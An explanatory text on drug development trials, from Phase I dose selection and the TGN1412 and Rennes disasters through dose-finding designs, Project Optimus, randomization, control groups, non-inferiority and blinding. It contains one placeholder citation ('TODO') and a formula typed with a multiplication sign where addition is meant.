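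For drugs that activate the immune system, 10% occupancy is a common choice for the lowest level likely to have an effect. Reaching it takes a concentration of K ÷ 9, or 0.031 micrograms per milliliter, which corresponds to a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, roughly a hundredth of what the men received. The 10% is a convention, and this calculation cannot prove that the lower dose would have been harmless, but some later evidence suggests it would have been. A Russian company restarted trials of the same antibody at 0.0001 mg/kg and went up to 0.007 mg/kg, and healthy volunteers tolerated it.

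A lower starting dose means more steps, and each step needs another group of people. Going from 0.001 mg/kg to 0.1 mg/kg takes seven doublings. The European Medicines Agency does not require sponsors to base the starting dose on the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) for every drug. It advises that the starting dose for healthy volunteers should normally be too low to produce the drug's intended effect. The sponsor may calculate that dose from MABEL, from the active dose or from the highest dose that caused no harm in animals, depending on how well it understands the drug's target and how reliably the animal results predict effects in people.

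### Rennes, 2016

MABEL would not have prevented the next disaster, which happened in Rennes, France, in January 2016. The research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474 there for the Portuguese drug maker Bial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances, and Bial hoped it would treat pain and anxiety. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and others had taken part in a food study, without serious adverse events. The harm occurred among six people who took repeated doses for five or six days.

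Six volunteers were taking 50 mg of the drug a day, half the largest single dose tested. After the fifth dose, one man fell ill and went to the hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man died, and *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* gives the cause as a hemorrhagic stroke. Others in the group went to the hospital with signs of brain damage.

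FDA put trials of all FAAH inhibitors on hold, including one of a Johnson & Johnson drug that was paused from January to December 2016. FDA and the European agency eventually concluded that BIA 10-2474 had harmed people by acting on something other than FAAH, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm. The animal studies of BIA 10-2474 had shown some warning signs. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, reports that some animals died as researchers raised the dose, and that others were weak and uncoordinated even at doses below the toxic range. But such signs are hard to interpret because toxicologists raise doses until animals fall ill.

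The 2007 guideline focused on the first single dose. The 2017 revision, which took effect in February 2018, also covers repeated doses and protocols that combine several parts. Each repeated-dose group should now have a sentinel too, and its expected exposure should normally stay within the range tolerated in the single-dose groups. If a drug works by blocking a target, the sponsor should consider the dose that blocks it completely, since a higher dose adds risk without further benefit.

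Some, but not all, of these rules would probably have helped in Rennes. A sentinel dosed one day ahead of the others would still have looked well when they started, and he would have needed a lead of nearly a week to protect them. The stopping rule would have made more difference. Dosing now stops at once when a participant is admitted to hospital and the drug may be the cause, so the other five would not have taken the sixth dose. Nobody can say how much of their injury that dose caused.

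### Raising the dose in cancer patients

Many cancer drugs are too toxic for healthy volunteers, so their Phase I trials enroll patients, usually people whose disease no longer responds to other treatment. A dose that is too low also harms these patients, because it uses up time they may not have. Investigators therefore accept serious side effects and look for the maximum tolerated dose.

Investigators look for the maximum tolerated dose by counting dose-limiting toxicities, side effects that the protocol defines in advance as unacceptable, usually within the first three or four weeks of treatment. The traditional method is the 3+3 rule. Three patients take the first dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three take a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the investigators raise the dose only if none of these three has one. As soon as two patients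 at a dose have dose-limiting toxicities, the dose is considered too high and the investigators return to a lower one. The maximum tolerated dose is the highest one at which no more than one patient in six had a dose-limiting toxicity.

If each patient has the same probability p of such a toxicity, and patients do not affect each other, the chance of moving up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

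The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is affected. The second is the chance that exactly one of them is affected, multiplied by the chance that none of the next three is.

| True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | None of first 3 | 1 of first 3, none of next 3 | Total chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 18% | 91% |
| 30% | 34% | 15% | 49% |
| 50% | 13% | 5% | 17% |

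At a dose that severely harms half of all patients, the rule still lets about one trial in six move to a higher dose. It can also stop a trial too early. Suppose that four doses in a row each have a true rate of severe harm of 10%, which most oncologists would accept. A trial has a 90.6% chance of passing each dose and about a 67% chance of passing all four, so a third of trials would stop at or before the fourth dose. The results are also imprecise. If one patient in six is severely harmed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to 64%.

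The rule also wastes information, since each decision depends only on the three or six patients at the current dose. The continual reassessment method (CRM), which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990, uses the results from every patient so far. The investigators first choose a target rate, often around 30%, and guess the rate for each dose. After each group, they use a statistical model to update these guesses from the results, and the next patients get the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

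Suppose the guesses for four doses are 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. None of three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity at the first dose, none of three at the second, and two of six at the third. A common version of the model raises all the guesses to the same power, chosen to fit the results best. Here that power is about 1.2, so the estimates become 3%, 10%, 24% and 44%. The third dose is closest to 30%, so the next patients take it. Under the 3+3 rule, the trial would have dropped back to the second dose, where the estimated risk of a dose-limiting toxicity is only 10%.

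CRM requires a statistician on hand and a model that doctors may not trust. The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), published by Liu and Yuan in 2015, is nearly as simple to run as 3+3. For a target toxicity rate of 30%, investigators raise the dose if the observed rate at the current dose is 23.6% or less, lower it if the rate is 35.9% or more, and otherwise stay. In the example, two out of six is 33%, so the trial also stays at the third dose under BOIN. With groups of three, BOIN and 3+3 often lead to the same decisions at first. But BOIN allows more than six patients at a dose, and it combines the results from all doses at the end to choose the maximum tolerated dose.

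In simulations, both newer methods usually find the right dose more often than 3+3 does. Neither can detect a toxicity that appears after the observation period, and both rest on the same assumption as 3+3, that the highest tolerable dose is the one to aim for. Trials that compare doses in more patients are needed to find out whether a lower dose would work as well.

### How dangerous Phase I is

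The TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 trials are famous partly because such disasters are rare. The largest analysis of healthy volunteers, led by Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania and published in The BMJ in 2015, covered 394 trials that Pfizer ran at its own sites between 2004 and 2011. Among 11,028 participants there were 34 serious adverse events (0.31%) and no deaths, according to Penn Today, the university's news service. The researchers attributed 11 of the events to the drug and seven to study procedures. The other 16 were unrelated to either, including a case of dengue fever. Nearly two-thirds of the participants had some adverse event, typically a headache or drowsiness, and 85% of the events were mild.

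That makes about one serious drug-related event per 1,000 participants. But the 11,028 participants were 4,620 individuals, because many took part more than once. If the 11 events happened to different people, about one person in 420 had one. Some volunteers take part in trials for years, and *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* notes that little is known about how their risk adds up. The data come from one company, which had a good reason to run its own sites carefully. The researchers warned against applying the results to biological drugs, the class that includes TGN1412.

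*Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 Bayer studies in which healthy men were the first people to take repeated doses of a new drug, the step that went wrong in Rennes. Of the 370 men on a drug, 62% had at least one adverse event, compared with 49% of the 126 on placebo. The investigators did not attribute any serious event to a drug. All three researchers worked for Bayer, and most of the drugs acted on blood vessels in well-understood ways. Finding no serious drug-related events in 370 men is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample is too small to reveal unlikely side effects.

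Deaths among healthy volunteers are rarer still. Specialists in early trials have counted 12 worldwide in about 50 years, five of them possibly caused by the drug, and estimate the risk at one in 500,000.

Phase I cancer trials are far more dangerous than those in healthy volunteers. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 trials with 4,604 children and adolescents, and about 2% of patients died from a side effect of the drug. Patients had, on average, slightly more than one severe or life-threatening side effect. Unlike healthy volunteers, they could hope to benefit, and about 10% of their cancers responded. The rate was 28% for blood cancers but only 3% for solid tumors, so a child with a solid tumor was not much more likely to respond than the average patient was to die from the treatment.

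## Small trials in patients

In Phase II, the sponsor gives the drug to patients who have the disease, to see whether it affects the disease at all and to choose a dose for the much larger trials of Phase III. Sponsors often split this work into a small trial that looks for an effect (Phase IIa) and a larger one that compares doses (Phase IIb).

A sponsor that misjudges whether a drug works either drops a useful drug or spends years testing a useless one. If it chooses the wrong dose, a drug that would have worked can fail, or the sponsor can win approval for a dose that makes patients needlessly ill.

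### One group and a benchmark

Federal rules describe Phase II trials as controlled, but in many cancer trials every patient takes the new drug. Investigators in these single-arm trials usually measure the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount, and compare it with a benchmark from earlier patients.

In 1989 the statistician Richard Simon published a two-stage trial design that limits how many patients lose time on a drug that does nothing. The investigators first choose a response rate too low to be worth pursuing, say 10%, and one that would justify further trials, say 30%. Then they choose the error rates they will accept, say a 5% chance of pursuing a drug with the low rate and a 20% chance of dropping a drug with the high one. A computer finds the plan that meets both limits and exposes the fewest patients, on average, to a drug with the low rate.

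Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020) give the plan for these figures in *Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials*. The investigators treat 10 patients and stop if at most one responds. Otherwise they treat 19 more and pursue the drug only if at least 6 of all 29 respond.

With a true response rate of 10%, the chance that none of the first 10 patients responds is 0.9^10, or 34.9%. The chance that exactly one responds is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 38.7%. The trial therefore stops early 73.6% of the time, and the average number of patients is 10 + 0.264 × 19, or about 15. The same arithmetic works for other response rates:

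| True response rate | Trial stops after 10 patients | Drug goes forward | Average number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 5% | 15 |
| 20% | 38% | 43% | 22 |
| 30% | 15% | 80% | 26 |

A trial that treated everyone at once would need 25 patients to meet the same limits. Pausing after 10 patients saves 10 on average if the drug is useless and adds at most 4 if it isn't. But a drug with a 30% response rate has a 15% chance of being dropped after the first 10 patients, which is most of its 20% total risk of being dropped.

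Simon also proposed a "minimax" version, which keeps the largest possible trial as small as it can. Here the trial treats 15 patients and then 10 more, for a maximum of 25, but if the drug is useless it treats 19.5 on average. Qin and colleagues prefer the first version for drugs that probably do little and the minimax version for drugs that look impressive. That makes sense because a good drug will usually go through both stages anyway.

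A drug can pass with six responses in 29 patients, a rate of 21%. That is well below the 30% the investigators hoped for, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 40%.

### When the benchmark is wrong

All of this assumes that 10% is the right figure to beat. Investigators can estimate it from historical data, as *Minimax and admissible adaptive two-stage designs in phase II clinical trials* explains, but the earlier patients may have been quite different from those in the trial. Trials often exclude people who are frail or have failing kidneys, and fitter patients tend to do better on any treatment. Care also improves, so a benchmark from ten years ago may be too low for patients today.

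Suppose that, for either reason, the patients in the trial would have a 20% response rate on the existing treatment. A new drug that is exactly as good would then pass Simon's test 43% of the time instead of 5%, and no one could detect the mistake from the trial's own data.

Tumors seldom shrink by themselves, so oncologists can learn something from a single-arm trial. But depression, back pain and eczema come and go, and people tend to join a trial when they feel worst, so many will feel better a month later whatever they take. A single-arm trial of a sugar pill for back pain could easily look like a success.

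In a small randomized trial, chance decides who gets the new drug, so selection, natural recovery and better care affect both groups alike. But the investigators have to measure the comparison rate instead of assuming it. Telling 30% from 10% with the same error limits takes roughly 50 patients per arm, or 100 in total instead of 29. For a rare cancer, recruiting the extra patients could take years.

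Qin and colleagues cite earlier work that favors single-arm trials for a drug given alone and judged by tumor shrinkage. This seems about right, because a single-arm trial of a combination can't show which drug shrank the tumor, and if the trial measures survival, the result depends heavily on who enrolled. Statisticians are also trying to improve single-arm trials, for instance with *BUDS*, a method for choosing two-stage designs when the benchmark is uncertain.

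### Why positive small trials overstate effects

Randomization makes the comparison fair, but a small trial that succeeds will usually still exaggerate the drug's effect. Suppose a trial with 40 patients in each arm tests a drug that lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg more than a placebo. If the change in pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations.

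The difference that the investigators measure will vary by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(1/40 + 1/40) = 0.224 standard deviations

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when a drug does nothing. The threshold here is 1.96 × 0.224, or about 0.44. This is larger than the true effect, so the trial would fail even if its estimate were exactly right. It can succeed only if chance raises the estimate at least 0.14 above the true effect, which happens about 27% of the time.

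The average estimate across those lucky trials is about 0.57, nearly twice the true effect of 0.3. Doctors would read that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5.7 mmHg when it really lowers it by 3. All the trials together, including the failures, would average 0.3. The exaggeration comes from looking only at the successes, as sponsors do when they decide which drugs to take into Phase III.

The exaggerated figure can make the next trial too small. A sponsor that took 0.57 as the true effect would calculate that about 50 patients per arm give an 80% chance of success. The real chance would be about 32%, and the sponsor would need 175 per arm to reach 80%. This is one reason drugs that did well in Phase II often fail later.

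Loosening the threshold helps a little. If the sponsor accepts a 10% chance of advancing a useless drug, about 52% of trials of the blood pressure drug succeed, and the average estimate from successful trials falls to 0.47, which is still well above 0.3. But useless drugs are twice as likely to pass as under a one-sided limit of 5%.

Testing several doses produces the same bias. Suppose the trial compares four doses with placebo, with 40 patients on each, and all four have the same true effect of 0.3. The best-looking dose will show an effect of about 0.46 on average, because the sponsor picks the luckiest group. A cautious sponsor would plan Phase III around a smaller effect than the one it saw.

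### Choosing the dose

For most diseases, the sponsor assigns patients at random to placebo or one of several doses and plots the effect against the dose. The curve often flattens at higher doses in the same way that the occupancy of TGN1412's target flattened at higher concentrations. If a dose gives half the maximum effect, four times that dose gives 80% of the maximum and nine times gives 90%. Going from four times to nine times more than doubles the amount of drug for an eighth more benefit, while the side effects may keep getting worse.

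Developers of cancer drugs have mostly skipped this step and used the maximum tolerated dose or one close to it. FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) traces this practice to older chemotherapy, where a somewhat higher dose often killed many more cancer cells. Those drugs were also not very selective for tumors over healthy tissue, and patients with no good alternative accepted severe side effects.

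Newer cancer drugs usually act on a particular molecule that the tumor depends on. Once the drug has blocked nearly all of that molecule, a higher dose adds little. Patients also take these drugs for months or years, so even mild diarrhea can become hard to bear and lead them to stop treatment. Dose-limiting toxicities, which investigators usually count only early in treatment, don't include such problems.

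### A dose that changed after approval

Ceritinib, a Novartis pill for lung cancers with a rearranged ALK gene, shows how this can go wrong. The FDA approved it in 2014 at 750 mg a day on an empty stomach, the maximum tolerated dose from Phase I. According to the original label, about 60% of patients who started at that dose had to reduce it at least once. The median time to the first reduction was 7 weeks, well after the usual observation period for dose-limiting toxicities.

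In a later trial, ASCEND-8, investigators randomly assigned 306 patients to ceritinib at 450 mg with food, 600 mg with food, or the approved 750 mg without food. *Efficacy and Safety of Ceritinib (450 mg/d or 600 mg/d) With Food* (Cho, Obermannova and colleagues, 2019) reports the side effects, and *Review of Therapeutic Strategies for Anaplastic Lymphoma Kinase-Rearranged Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* gives the response rates for the 198 previously untreated patients.

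| Daily dose | Patients whose dose was cut | Patients with gut side effects | Response rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 mg with food | 24% | 76% | 78% (67–87%) |
| 600 mg with food | 65% | 83% | 73% (58–84%) |
| 750 mg fasting | 61% | 92% | 76% (64–85%) |

Patients who took 450 mg did as well as those who took 750 mg, and far fewer had to reduce their dose. *Targeting ALK Rearrangements in NSCLC* reports that the trial's data on drug levels in the blood led the FDA to approve 450 mg with food, and Novartis's label still gives that dose.

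Food raises the amount of ceritinib that the body absorbs. *ASCEND-8* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2017) found similar blood levels in patients who took 450 mg after a meal and patients who took the original dose of 750 mg without one, but the patients on 750 mg had more nausea and diarrhea. People sometimes cite ceritinib as proof that less drug works just as well, but the trial doesn't quite show that, because both groups had about the same amount of drug in their blood.

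The response rates are also imprecise, because the 450 mg and 750 mg groups had only about 73 previously untreated patients each. The true rate at 450 mg could be about 11 points lower or 16 points higher than at 750 mg, but the matching blood levels make a much lower rate unlikely.

Ceritinib is one of several cancer drugs whose doses changed after approval. *TODO*, a paper on trial design, also lists the chemotherapy drug cabazitaxel and the leukemia drug gemtuzumab ozogamicin.

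### Project Optimus

In 2021 FDA's cancer center began Project Optimus to make companies settle the dose before approval. Its main recommendations are in the 2024 guidance. FDA wants companies to randomly assign patients to two or more doses and compare tumor responses and side effects. It also wants them to count how many patients take every planned dose, how many need a reduction or a break, and how many stop treatment. FDA suggests considering blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing the dose, because those who know it may assume the higher dose works better.

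The guidance isn't binding, but FDA warns that it may put a trial on clinical hold if the sponsor has not justified the dose. FDA also does not accept a drug's place in one of its faster approval programs as an excuse for failing to do so.

Sponsors can compare doses before the pivotal trial or include an extra dose arm in that trial. FDA does not require enough patients to prove that one dose is better or that the doses are equally good. A trial large enough to prove either would often cost too much, since reliably distinguishing a 40% response rate from a 35% one takes nearly 1,500 patients per arm.

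A small comparison can favor a dose that is too low. If the true response rates are 40% and 30%, and each dose is given to 40 patients, the worse dose will look at least as good about one time in five. Blood levels and laboratory measurements can reduce that risk, as they did for ceritinib, and FDA asks sponsors to use them along with the response rates. Some risk will remain, and losing a quarter of the responses is a serious harm to patients with a deadly cancer.

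The case for accepting it is that the comparison may never happen after approval. The FDA notes that such trials can be hard to complete once doctors can prescribe the drug. Drug companies also have little reason to pay for them, because lower doses usually mean lower sales, according to KFF Health News' *How Much of a Cancer Drug Is Too Much?* It cites an estimate that the US health system could have saved about $31 billion in 2024 if patients had taken the lowest necessary doses of 29 expensive cancer drugs. In ceritinib's class, only one of the seven ALK drugs in the review *Hepatotoxicity of new-generation ALK inhibitors versus crizotinib* had its dose optimized in a randomized trial.

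FDA has since extended the approach to radioactive cancer drugs in a draft, *Oncology Therapeutic Radiopharmaceuticals* (2025). Its newest related document, the draft *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (November 2026), advises sponsors on protocols for first-in-human and other early trials. That draft is part of Operation TrialBlazer, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on early-phase IND studies for solid tumors*. The 2024 guidance remains the main text on comparing doses.

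In the description of a research project that began in September 2025, the FDA acknowledged that nobody yet knows how best to find the right dose through randomized trials, or how to do it for combinations of drugs. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 722 papers on methods for early cancer trials. About 68% proposed a new design, and about 7% mainly compared existing ones.

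## Random assignment, control arms and blinding

By the time a drug reaches its pivotal trials, the sponsor usually has some reason to think it works, but still has to show that the drug caused any improvement in patients. Comparing people who take the drug with people who don't isn't enough when doctors and patients choose who takes it, because their reasons often also affect how the patient fares.

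Suppose a disease kills 40% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, and there are 1,000 patients of each kind. A new drug does nothing, but doctors hesitate to give it to very ill people, so 700 mild and 300 severe patients take it. Of those 1,000 people, 70 + 120 = 190 die, or 19%. Of the 1,000 who don't take it, 30 + 280 = 310 die, or 31%. The drug appears to cut the death rate by more than a third, although it has no effect.

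Researchers who record how ill each patient is can compare severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild. But they can't correct for things nobody wrote down, such as how frail a patient looked to the doctor, or for causes nobody has discovered.

Random assignment deals with both. A coin toss that decides who gets the drug has no connection with a patient's age, frailty or genes. Suppose 30% of patients carry an unknown gene that makes the disease worse. With 100 patients in each arm, the shares of carriers in the two arms will differ by less than 13 percentage points in 95% of trials. With 1,000 in each arm, they will differ by less than about 4. Randomization therefore leaves only chance differences between the groups, and the standard error from the previous section already allows for those.

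### Assigning the patients

A statistician usually prepares the list of assignments before the first patient enrolls. Simple coin tosses can leave a small trial lopsided. With 20 patients, 14 or more end up in the same arm about one time in nine. Statisticians therefore often assign patients in blocks. In a block of four, two patients get the drug and two get the control treatment, in random order. This keeps the arms nearly even throughout the trial, so if care improves along the way, both arms benefit about equally.

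If a characteristic such as the hospital or the stage of disease strongly affects the outcome, the statistician can make a separate randomization list for each category, or stratum. This helps only if each list is made in blocks, since separate coin tosses in each hospital would balance the arms within hospitals no better than one series of tosses for the whole trial.

*Efficacy and Safety of Mycobacterium indicus pranii as an adjunct therapy* describes random assignment and blinding in a tuberculosis trial with 1,022 patients at seven Indian centers. An independent statistician drew up a randomization list for each center in blocks of a fixed size. The vials were labeled only with numbers, and a person with no stake in the trial kept the code that linked the numbers to the treatments.

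The doctor who enrolls patients must not know the next assignment, a safeguard called allocation concealment. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* explains that doctors who can foresee an assignment may change what they tell a patient about the trial, or become more or less willing to approach one. A doctor who believes in the new drug might see that the next place is in the control arm and suggest that a promising patient come back next week. The groups are then no longer comparable, even though the assignment list is still random.

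Blocks make such guesses easier when everyone can see who got what. In a block of four, the last assignment is always predictable, and so is the third if the first two patients got the same treatment. On average, a doctor who knows the block size and keeps count can predict one-third of all assignments with certainty. Statisticians can prevent this by varying the block size at random and keeping it secret.

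### The streptomycin trial

A British trial published in 1948 is famous mainly for its use of concealment, according to the James Lind Library's *Medical Research Council (1948)*. The Medical Research Council, a public research funder, tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, then the leading cause of death among young adults in Europe and North America. John Crofton, a doctor who ran the trial's branch at London's Brompton Hospital, recalls it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004).

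Britain was short of dollars after the war and could buy only a little streptomycin. The Medical Research Council needed no control group for two forms of tuberculosis that almost always killed, since any survivor was evidence that the drug worked. It did need one for tuberculosis of the lungs, because patients often recovered without the drug, even at an advanced stage, and because, as *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* notes, the disease's many stages responded differently to treatment. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that with so little of the drug available, it would be unethical not to find out how much it added to bed rest, the standard treatment.

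The trial took patients aged 15 to 30 with rapidly worsening disease in both lungs. Each hospital had one series of numbered, sealed envelopes for men and another for women, with the treatment assignments in an order based on random numbers. Staff opened the next envelope only after the coordinating center had accepted a patient. The card inside was marked S for streptomycin or C for control. The control patients got bed rest without a placebo. Three specialists graded the monthly X-rays without knowing which patients had received the drug.

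After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. Crofton gives 15 deaths in the bed-rest group, but The Clinical Times gives death rates of 7% and 27%, which match 4 and 14 deaths. If streptomycin did nothing, a gap that large would arise by chance in roughly 1 in 100 trials.

The advantage shrank afterwards. After a year, 12 of the streptomycin patients and 24 of the control patients had died, so nearly all the benefit came in the first six months. The bacteria had become resistant, especially after the fourth month, and doctors soon learned to combine streptomycin with a second drug.

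Neither group knew it was in a trial, which an ethics board would reject today. Crofton believes the prestige of the committee's chairman, who had been one of Churchill's doctors, helped reassure the clinicians.

### Why patients stay in their assigned group

Some patients assigned to a drug never take it, and others stop. Leaving them out of the analysis or counting them with the control arm brings back the problem that randomization solved, because patients who don't take the drug as assigned may differ in other ways from those who do.

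The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of drugs to prevent deaths after a heart attack, reported results in 1980 for men assigned to the drug clofibrate. About 15% of those who took most of their pills died within five years, compared with about 25% of those who didn't. This difference can't be credited to the drug, because the figures in the placebo arm were about 15% and 28%. Men who reliably take a dummy pill evidently differ from men who don't, in ways that help them survive.

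Under the intention-to-treat principle, statisticians analyze patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they went on to take. Suppose a drug halves the death rate from 20% to 10%, and a quarter of the patients stop taking it at once. If those who stop have an average risk, the drug arm's death rate will be 12.5%, and the trial will show a benefit of 7.5 points instead of 10. The smaller figure is a fair estimate of what happens when doctors prescribe the drug, but it understates what the drug does for people who take it.

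### What the control arm gets

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is the American edition of a guideline that regulators and industry in the United States, Europe and Japan developed together. It covers five kinds of control.

| Control | What the comparison group gets | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | A dummy that looks like the drug, often on top of standard treatment | Conditions that fluctuate, where patients can safely wait | Often unethical if a proven treatment prevents serious harm |
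| No treatment | The same care without the study drug | Treatments that researchers can't disguise, with an outcome such as death | Everyone knows who got the drug |
| Another dose | A lower or higher dose of the same drug | Drugs whose effects would reveal a placebo | If all doses do equally well, perhaps none of them works |
| Active drug | An existing treatment | Diseases too dangerous to leave untreated | Needs many patients, and a finding of "no worse" can mislead |
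| External | The comparison group is outside the trial, often patients from earlier years | Large, fast effects that rarely happen by themselves | Groups may differ in ways nobody measured |

People in a placebo group can improve because they believe in the pill, recover naturally, get extra attention from staff or take other medicines. These effects also occur in the drug group, so subtracting the placebo group's result from the drug group's leaves the drug's own effect.

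The single-arm trials in the previous section compare their results with benchmarks from earlier patients, which are called external controls. External controls usually make the new drug look better than it is, even when the earlier patients seem similar to those in the trial, so FDA expects a much larger difference and stronger statistical evidence than it would from a randomized trial.

### Showing that a drug is no worse

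Many sponsors that compare a new drug with an existing one run non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the margin. They do this rather than try to show that the new drug is better because two working drugs usually differ little in effect, and a new drug may be worth having for its lower price or milder side effects.

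The margin can't be larger than the smallest advantage over placebo that the old drug reliably shows. Otherwise a new drug within the margin might work no better than a placebo. Suppose earlier trials show that the old drug helps at least 12 more patients in every 100 than a placebo does. The sponsor wants to keep at least half of that effect, so it sets the margin at 6 patients in every 100.

In the new trial, 60% of patients respond to the old drug and 58% to the new one. With 1,000 patients in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.3 points worse to 2.3 points better, so the trial fails because the interval includes 6 points worse. With 2,000 in each arm and the same response rates, the lower end of the interval is about 5 points worse, and the trial succeeds.

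All of this assumes that the old drug worked in the new trial, which the trial can't show. Suppose the investigators enroll many people with mild depression who would have recovered anyway. About 60% respond in both arms, and 60% would have responded to a placebo. Neither drug helped these patients, yet the new one meets the test for non-inferiority, so a useless drug could win approval this way.

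FDA uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to tell a working drug from one that works less well or not at all. A trial that finds one treatment better than another has demonstrated assay sensitivity. A successful non-inferiority trial can't demonstrate it alone, so it depends on earlier trials in which the old drug regularly beat a placebo under similar conditions. For many infections this is easy to show, because antibiotics cure far more people than recover unaided. But in depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies, drugs that undoubtedly work often fail to beat a placebo in individual trials. Without a record of regularly beating a placebo, FDA does not consider a finding of non-inferiority to be evidence that the new drug works.

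Non-inferiority trials can also give sponsors less incentive to be careful. If patients skip their pills or don't have the disease, the two arms look more alike, which hurts the sponsor in a placebo-controlled trial but can help it in a non-inferiority trial. For the same reason, intention-to-treat analysis is not the cautious choice in a non-inferiority trial, and statisticians usually also check the results among patients who followed the protocol.

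Chains of such trials carry a further risk, which Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) call bio-creep in *A victim of its own progress*. If drug B may be 6 points worse than drug A, and drug C 6 points worse than B, then C could be 12 points worse than A, which in the example above would make it no better than a placebo. Sponsors can guard against this by setting each margin from the original placebo-controlled trials.

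When a trial compares a new drug with an old one, the best protection against a misleading result is a third arm that gets a placebo. If the old drug beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the new drug has probably failed. If neither beats it, the trial couldn't have detected a working drug and provides little evidence about the new one.

### Placebo when a treatment exists

A placebo arm means withholding treatment from people who could have had it. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. The 2024 version lets them use a placebo instead if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons and the participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. A paragraph in an earlier version seemed to rule out placebos wherever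 a treatment existed, and *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* counts it among the most controversial of its time.

FDA's guideline sets a similar limit. It is generally inappropriate to withhold a treatment that prevents death or permanent damage, but otherwise people may agree to some discomfort if they know what treatments exist and nobody pressures them.

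Lev and colleagues, neurologists in Israel, argue that trials of drugs to prevent migraine no longer fit the second exception. When researchers test a painkiller for a single attack, a patient on placebo can take another medicine within hours. In a prevention trial, patients stay on placebo for 12 to 24 weeks, although the American Headache Society has recommended a newer class of preventive drugs as a first choice since 2024. Lev and colleagues think months of frequent attacks may also make the disease chronic. They concede that there is little direct evidence of this from placebo arms, and base their argument on the harm being foreseeable.

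There is still a strong scientific reason to use a placebo in migraine trials. In prevention trials, attacks fall by at least half in about 21% of patients on placebo, and the drugs' advantage over placebo varies between trials, so a non-inferiority trial would be hard to interpret. Lev and colleagues suggest three-arm trials with a shorter or smaller placebo arm. This seems a sensible compromise, but it doesn't fully answer their own objection because some people would still go without treatment.

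The objection to placebos is stronger in erythropoietic protoporphyria, a rare disease in which light causes severe pain. *New pharmacotherapies for the erythropoietic protoporphyrias* reports that Europe's regulator, when it assessed an earlier drug for the disease, judged a placebo trial unethical because of the pain. Sponsors still test all the newer drugs against placebo, and two of those programs require patients to agree to stay in sunlight until symptoms develop.

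Sponsors can often reduce the harm:

- In an add-on trial, everyone keeps taking the standard treatment, and chance decides who also gets the new drug. This is common in cancer and epilepsy.
- With early escape, patients who get worse leave the study treatment at once, and the need to leave counts as an outcome.
- In a randomized withdrawal trial, everyone takes the drug first. Chance then decides who switches to placebo, and the researchers see who relapses. The result may exaggerate the benefit for ordinary patients, since people who couldn't tolerate the drug have already dropped out.

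Short placebo periods can be acceptable even in children. *Placebo in Paediatric Clinical Trials* gives the example of four to eight weeks on placebo, with close monitoring, for children with mild or moderate high blood pressure that has not damaged any organs.

### Who is blinded, and how blinding fails

Randomization makes the groups comparable at the start, and blinding keeps people from treating or judging them differently afterwards. In a double-blind trial, the patients, the investigators and any sponsor staff involved in treatment or assessment do not know who is getting which treatment. Without blinding, patients on the real drug may report feeling better because they expect to, doctors may give extra medicines to patients on placebo, and analysts may find reasons to leave out an inconvenient result.

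Blinding is a separate safeguard from concealment, which ends once the patient has an assignment. Researchers can conceal the next assignment in almost any trial, even one that compares surgery with pills, but they can't always blind the patients. They can usually blind the people who assess the outcome, as in the streptomycin trial, where the X-ray readers were blinded. When two drugs look different, researchers can keep patients blinded by giving each one a real pill of one drug and a dummy of the other.

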